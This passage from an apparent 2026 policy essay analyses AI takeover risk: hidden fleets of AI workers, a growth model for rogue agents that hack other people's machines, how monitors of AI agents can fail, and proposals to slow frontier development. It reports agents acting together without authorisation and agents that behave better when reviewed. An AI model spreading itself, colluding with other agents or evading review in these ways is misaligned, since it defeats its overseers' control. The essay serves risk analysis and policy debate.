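A shared aim is most plausible among copies of one model, because they have the same training. But if a million copies work for a million customers, each copy also has different instructions. Models from rival companies have less in common, and one company's models might help people against another's. Karnofsky accepts that such a balance of power is a reasonable objection to many stories about AI, but says it would not help if the AIs preferred to side with each other.

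Hundreds of AI agents already acted together without authorisation in July 2026. But cooperating on a short task is much easier than keeping a plan secret for years across many companies.

Access looks like the hardest condition to meet. Epoch AI's estimate implies 15 workers per chip, so a hidden force of 1 million AI workers would need about 67,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.1 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 73 megawatts, as much as 60,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide, though its owners could disguise its purpose. The AIs could also spread across other people's machines.

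Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts people would act on them in time. He points out that in civil wars, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. His argument makes a good case that a large hostile population would be dangerous, but gives no reason to think one is likely.

### When a group of rogue agents could grow

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models how a group of rogue agents might spread across other people's machines. The agents break into computers or steal access to AI services, then use them to start more agents. The group loses members when defenders shut them down or their access runs out.

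Suppose the group loses a fraction μ of its members each period, and a successful break-in adds κ new agents for each existing one. On average, the group grows if its chance of success exceeds μ/κ. If it loses 20% of its members each period and a success would double its size (κ = 1), it needs to succeed more than 20% of the time to grow.

If the agents work alone, the size of the group makes no difference, because gains and losses rise in proportion. If they all work on the same break-in, a larger group can explore more possible ways in, and its chance of success rises:

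p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. The group then grows only if its size exceeds

N₀ × ((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

The group shrinks below this threshold and keeps growing above it, even though no single agent has become more capable. Ecologists have found the same pattern, called the strong Allee effect, in animals that depend on one another to survive.

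In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and the group needs a 20% success rate to grow. β is 0.035, so doubling the group prevents only about 2.4% of its failures. Even so, the group reaches the threshold for growth at 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that 500 were safe. We calculated how the threshold would move if one assumption changed.

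| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 agents |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 agents |
| Extra agents help twice as much (β = 0.07) | 86 agents |
| Extra agents help half as much (β = 0.0175) | 13,400 agents |
| The group loses members twice as fast | 1.7 million agents |

The threshold is far too sensitive for the figure of 463 to mean much. But the last row suggests that finding and shutting down rogue agents quickly could be a very strong defence.

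The model assumes that the supply of vulnerable computers does not run out, that a large group of agents is no easier to detect than a small one, and that agents can divide the search without getting in one another's way. The second assumption is doubtful, since 10,000 rogue agents would probably attract more attention than ten. The third is uncertain. Many of the team experiments described earlier found little or no benefit from extra agents, but Crawley and Tanaka cite a study of software tasks in which success kept rising up to 1,024 agents, though more and more slowly.

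They stress that their model is "not an exact prediction" and cannot show whether today's agents are near a threshold. To find out, they propose *population pacing*, in which a developer would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment, measure how well each larger group can hack, and repeat the tests for every new model. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents.

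### Power without cooperation

AI could also be dangerous if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, police and officials, and these people can refuse to help. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A small group commanding millions of obedient AI workers could watch opponents, spread propaganda and run a bureaucracy without many people's help.

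*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this kind of human takeover separately from a takeover by AI. The two call for different precautions. Training AI systems to obey their owners makes them less likely to revolt but more useful to a would-be dictator. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, though whoever controls the training could undo this.

Competition is the best reason to doubt that one group could get so far ahead. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. But a lead of a few months might matter much more in a fast takeoff. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI covers half the distance in the last three months, so a company three months ahead could finish when its closest rival was only halfway.

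Police and soldiers also do physical work, which AI cannot take over without capable robots. Until such robots exist, a group with millions of AI workers would need many people to enforce its orders, and those people could refuse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping power spread out by distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. But wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse the technology.

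### Supervising millions of copies

If each of a million employees had an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal from their employer, about 10,000 would be willing and the other 990,000 could report them. If a million copies of one model share a single 1% chance of having the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of thieves is the same, but if the copies have the flaw, there are no honest copies to report the theft.

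People cannot watch this many agents directly. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces text about 18 times as fast as a person can read, so reading everything from a million agents would take about 18 million people on every shift.

Human reviewers may not need to read everything the agents do. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 actions has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action, whether the agents take a million actions a day or a trillion. A team of fixed size can therefore find a common flaw in a fleet of any size, and the developer can then correct it in every copy more easily than an employer could retrain a million people.

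Sampling works only if the reviewers recognise harm and the agents do not behave better when they expect a review. It also comes too late for rare actions that do enormous damage the first time. To catch those, developers need AI monitors that check every action and can be scaled up along with the agents. But a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it checks, because even models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes.

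### Months instead of decades

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In this version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a much riskier course.

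The danger of a fast change is that technology would speed up while human thought, elections and court cases would not. If everything sped up equally, history would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly likens political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

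The best reply is that what governments regulate may change more slowly than AI. Factories take years to build and hospitals take years to adopt new methods, which gives lawmakers time. AI could also help officials draft rules and foresee problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but some decisions would come before good advisers existed. An agreement to share power, for example, is much easier to reach before anyone knows who will have it. They recommend designing such agreements now and removing rules that make it hard for governments to use AI.

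Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. By the end of September, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended closer outside scrutiny of AI companies. Governments can evidently act within months when something alarms them, but neither measure limits what a company may build.

### Proposals to slow down

The idea of "pacing the frontier", or slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up, spread in the summer of 2026. Siegler (2026) discussed it that August in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, and employees of the leading AI companies supported it in an open letter.

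In September, Amodei endorsed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but he believed an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

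His second essay, on 30 November, set out principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency or licensed auditor would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
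- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. Suppose a company takes 100 days to build each model and uses it to help build the next. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 160 days, and probably less, because the previous model could continue the research. If AI cut the cycle to ten days, the same wait could stretch it to 70 days, seven times as long.

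Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. Smaller experiments have continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short by January.

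OpenAI's pauses have also been short. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197*, on the blog thezvi, that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators too.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed measuring progress by *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts text, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Companies would agree on a threshold and not train models past it until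 they could monitor them properly. Pachocki has not named a threshold, and he concedes that better reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

Some critics think these plans are far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

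### Limits on computing

A company could break most of these promises in secret by running more AI researchers than it admits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and publish how they divide their computing, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The log would cover the agents a company runs internally as well as the models it trains.

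Under a cap on the share of computing used to improve AI, companies would move chips from that work to serving customers and safety research. In an example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing to improve AI and 19% to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A simple check gives a similar answer. If a company's total computing quadruples in a year, 15% of next year's total is 60% of this year's, close to the 64% it used before the cap. A capped company would therefore stay about a year behind where it would otherwise be. The cap would mainly slow the research that makes AI workers more capable. It would not reduce the number of those workers in the economy, and might increase it, because customers would get most of the freed chips.

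The boundary between safety research and other research would be hard to enforce. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count towards the cap any job that improves ability, even if it also improves safety. They say a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that year to agree on something more lasting.

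### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

A government that slows its own companies might want to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without letting a rival country catch up. Gan finds that the government can guarantee both only if safety research works quickly enough, and nobody has measured how quickly it works.

The main figures in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The government allows up to 12 months of delay and a risk of about 5% a month from three companies combined.

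Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they had all of the companies' computing, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, so safety research could be somewhat less productive than Gan assumes. If it were less than 57% as productive, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the schedule.

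Gan also tests a plan in which companies use all their computing for safety research for the first year, then develop AI along the original path, a year late. Because computing has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, which leaves much more for safety. The plan fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

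The plan would be very hard to carry out, because customers would get no service for 30 months and companies would lose the revenue that pays for their chips. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version could begin with 7.5 months of safety research and deprive customers of only 4.1% of the value of five years' service.

All of these results rest on judgements. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's view that strict rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%, but Gan's productivity thresholds stay the same at lower risks if the ceiling falls in proportion. A more serious problem is that lessons from today's models may not apply to much stronger ones. If half of those lessons became useless during takeoff, the plan would need safety research to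 be more productive than Gan assumes.

### The case against slowing

The American government has resisted a general slowdown. In September, Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But his administration is open to some checks. Siegler reports that in August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release.

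Rivalry with China is the most common reason for not slowing down. Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, so a one-year American delay would put China ahead if it continued at the same pace.

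But ChinaTalk argues that China would probably slow down too, because its developers train on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. Without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Limiting American computing would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. The lead should therefore survive a short slowdown, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants, unless China agrees to slow down as well.

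American rivals may not wait either. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone could lose customers and influence without making the world much safer, which is why Amodei wants a law.

A law would itself concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from new competitors. Amodei's plan reduces this danger somewhat by applying only to companies at or near the frontier and by requiring the authorities to follow a clear procedure. But it would still give a few officials great influence over a technology that could help them stay in power.

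Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

If losing control of AI would kill everyone, however, reducing the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million lives on average. On these assumptions, even a small gain in safety would justify a year's delay. It is harder to know whether delay would make AI safer, because it could also let a less careful developer take the lead.
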